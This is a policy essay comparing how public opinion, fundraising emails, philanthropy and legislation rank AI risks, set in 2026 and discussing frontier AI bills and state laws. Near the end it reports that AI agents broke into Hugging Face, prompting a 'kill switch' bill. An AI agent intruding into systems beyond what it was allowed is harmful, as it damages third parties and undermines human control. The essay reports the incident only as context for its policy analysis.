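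The clearest case of limited agenda space is the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The government explained that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. A two-day summit has to leave subjects out. An executive order can be longer, and the one President Biden issued that same week covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic dangers.

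*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers the argument that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms. It finds the argument's premises largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has held steady and in some cases grown. This is reasonable evidence that attention hasn't collapsed, but it might have grown faster without the warnings.

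### What lawmakers have proposed

The panic that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation reached Congress within days. On 15 September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

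Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. Bills compete mainly for floor time. As long as no AI bill got any, a bill about catastrophe couldn't have displaced one about children there, though it could still have taken up committee and staff time.

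By early December, Congress had three serious proposals on the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Of three federal AI proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

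Many other proposals and laws address other risks. This table sorts the main ones, including several from earlier in the story:

| Risk | Proposals in Congress | State and local law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts; Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act; a "kill switch" bill | Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Jobs | Workforce part of the draft Great American AI Act; Hawley's bill on disclosing AI layoffs | A question about automation on New York's layoff notices |
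| Children | SAFE KIDS Act; Hawley's bill on minors and chatbots | California's 2025 law on companion chatbots |
| Data centers | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium bill | 2025 laws in Texas and Oregon on large users of power; 40 local restrictions |
| Concentrated power | Sanders's bill to put AI company stock in a public fund | None as ambitious |

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state frontier laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's chatbot law requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. The Texas law lets the state cut power to large new users in an emergency, and Oregon's makes data centers pay more of the cost of supplying them with power.

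The same politicians often work on several AI risks. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Sen. Adam Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years". Three months earlier, he and the Republican John Curtis had introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require design guardrails and parental settings for chatbots (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft summarized in the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, covers frontier AI and the workforce in adjacent titles. These examples fit Price and Connelly's claim that people can worry about two things at once.

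A bill's definitions can also crowd out some risks in a subtler way. Under the July text of Rep. Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". One qualifying case is a model helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. On a plain reading, a chatbot that contributed to 500 suicides over several years would not qualify, and neither would software that put a million people out of work. The definition separates sudden from gradual harm rather than future from present harm, so an agent that caused more than $1 billion in damage in one attack tomorrow could qualify.

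The state laws use the same phrase. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the Great American AI Act left it out. Under that draft, deaths in separate incidents might in principle be counted together, so omitting those two words could mean that a law about catastrophe also protects people whom AI harms one at a time.

### Four rankings of the same risks

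The table below compares five risks. The public column combines Trippenbach and colleagues' American message test with Social Change Lab's British trial, and the email column uses Free Systems' count of Democratic appeals in 2026.

| Risk | Public willingness to act | Fundraising emails | Philanthropy | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | Extinction last in both tests; weapons of mass destruction third of six in the American one | Below fourth | First by a wide margin | First in detail and reach among federal bills; laws in three states |
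| Jobs | First in the American test; middling in the British one | Fourth | Far below catastrophe | Low |
| Children | Second in the American test; untested in Britain | Below fourth | Far below catastrophe | Middle, with federal bills and state law |
| Data centers | Untested in America; environmental harm first in Britain | Second | Far below catastrophe | First in local restrictions; low in Congress |
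| Concentrated power | Inequality, the closest theme, in the bottom half of the American test | First | Far below catastrophe | Low |

No risk ranks first everywhere. Extinction ranks last with the public, while preventing catastrophe gets the most philanthropic money. Concentrated power is the leading risk in the emails, but few laws address it. Risks to children do well in the American message test but are not among the leading risks in the emails, perhaps because parents can fear for their children without a billionaire to blame.

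The public and Congress differ less on AI risk than the word "catastrophe" suggests. The American test treated weapons of mass destruction and extinction as separate themes, and the weapons theme did better, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe also starts with such weapons, so a senator can vote for the bill because of concern about bioterrorism without accepting the extinction argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

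The columns also describe different people. The tests sampled American and British adults, the emails went to people already on Democratic mailing lists, and a handful of rich donors supplied most of the philanthropic money. Social Change Lab's own proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, warned that messages which work in a controlled setting may not mobilize people outside it. Each group could rank the risks sincerely and with good information and still disagree with the others.

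The philanthropy column needs care because no comparable total exists for each of the other four risks. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program covering AI's effects on areas including work, democracy and education. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, about one-eighteenth of what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

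A gap that size doesn't prove that concern about extinction crowded out other work. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the burst of extinction warnings. That raised its annual support by about 65 percent. Ford's annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias in AI, roughly quadrupled. Ford may have settled these grants before the warnings could influence it, and two recipients may not represent the whole field. But Ford doesn't appear to have moved money from these groups to extinction risk, and Dustin Moskovitz's money, which pays for much of the safety work, might never have gone to them.

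### Small gifts and large ones

The table partly supports the theory that small donors push politics toward present, partisan grievances while large donors push it toward catastrophe. Money and oligarchy lead the list of topics in the emails, and the Trump administration's use of AI, which only one party would raise money on, comes third. The grants focus mainly on catastrophe.

Political fundraising emails about AI raise far less money than AI safety grants provide. Even if each of the 73 AI emails that Free Systems counted had raised a generous $100,000, the total would have been $7.3 million, less than half a percent of the year's expected safety grants. Small-dollar appeals probably influence AI policy more by showing candidates what their supporters want to hear than through the money they raise.

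Large donors also disagree with each other. The $125 million behind Leading the Future came from people who see heavy regulation as the danger, while Public First's donors wanted safeguards. The theory fits foundation grants but not rich people's political money in general.

Attention to data centers would harm work on catastrophic risk only if the two competed, and so far they have often helped each other. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez defended their data center moratorium partly as a matter of human safety. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The legislators who fear catastrophe most would therefore leave California's chatbot law and many other state protections in place.

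Work on catastrophic AI risk does conflict with other AI campaigns in two ways. First, ControlAI refuses to support data center moratoriums, and the time a campaigner gives to one cause can't go to the other. Second, partisan fundraising may make it harder to win votes from both parties. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and its chances depend on finding more. A fundraising email that presents AI as a tool of Trump and his billionaires may work well on a Democratic list but make it harder for a Republican to vote for a Democrat's AI bill. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* warns that American climate politics became partisan in this way over two decades. If small-dollar politics does damage work on catastrophic risk, it may do so by making AI a partisan subject rather than by changing which risks people discuss.

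Other events also compete for lawmakers' time. The week the new bills appeared, House and Senate committees were questioning Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about whether chips had reached China through a customer. The hearings concerned neither extinction nor any of the present harms in the table. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings once Democrats control Congress in January.

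### Why the rankings don't reveal causes

Philanthropy and the strongest federal bills both prioritize catastrophic AI risks. Donors paid for years of research and advocacy that lawmakers could draw on, but the timing suggests that the bills also had other causes.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By 23 July, House members had introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill directly to the attack. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. This alarm came from inside the industry and did not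 need fundraising emails to spread.

The break-in can't explain everything either, because California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law about ten months earlier. Safety groups and Anthropic supported that law, so donors and a company may have mattered more there than any incident. Frontier AI may also be easier to regulate than AI's effects on jobs. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, whereas a law on AI and jobs would have to cover nearly every employer in the country.

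Candidates' fundraising emails put concentrated power first and Congress does little about it, but we can't infer the effect of fundraising from that. A bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies would face fierce opposition even if every Democrat had written to donors about it. The emails might also have changed what candidates promised without changing what they could pass. To isolate the effect of alarm, researchers would need to compare the bills sponsored and dropped by similar lawmakers who heard different amounts of it.
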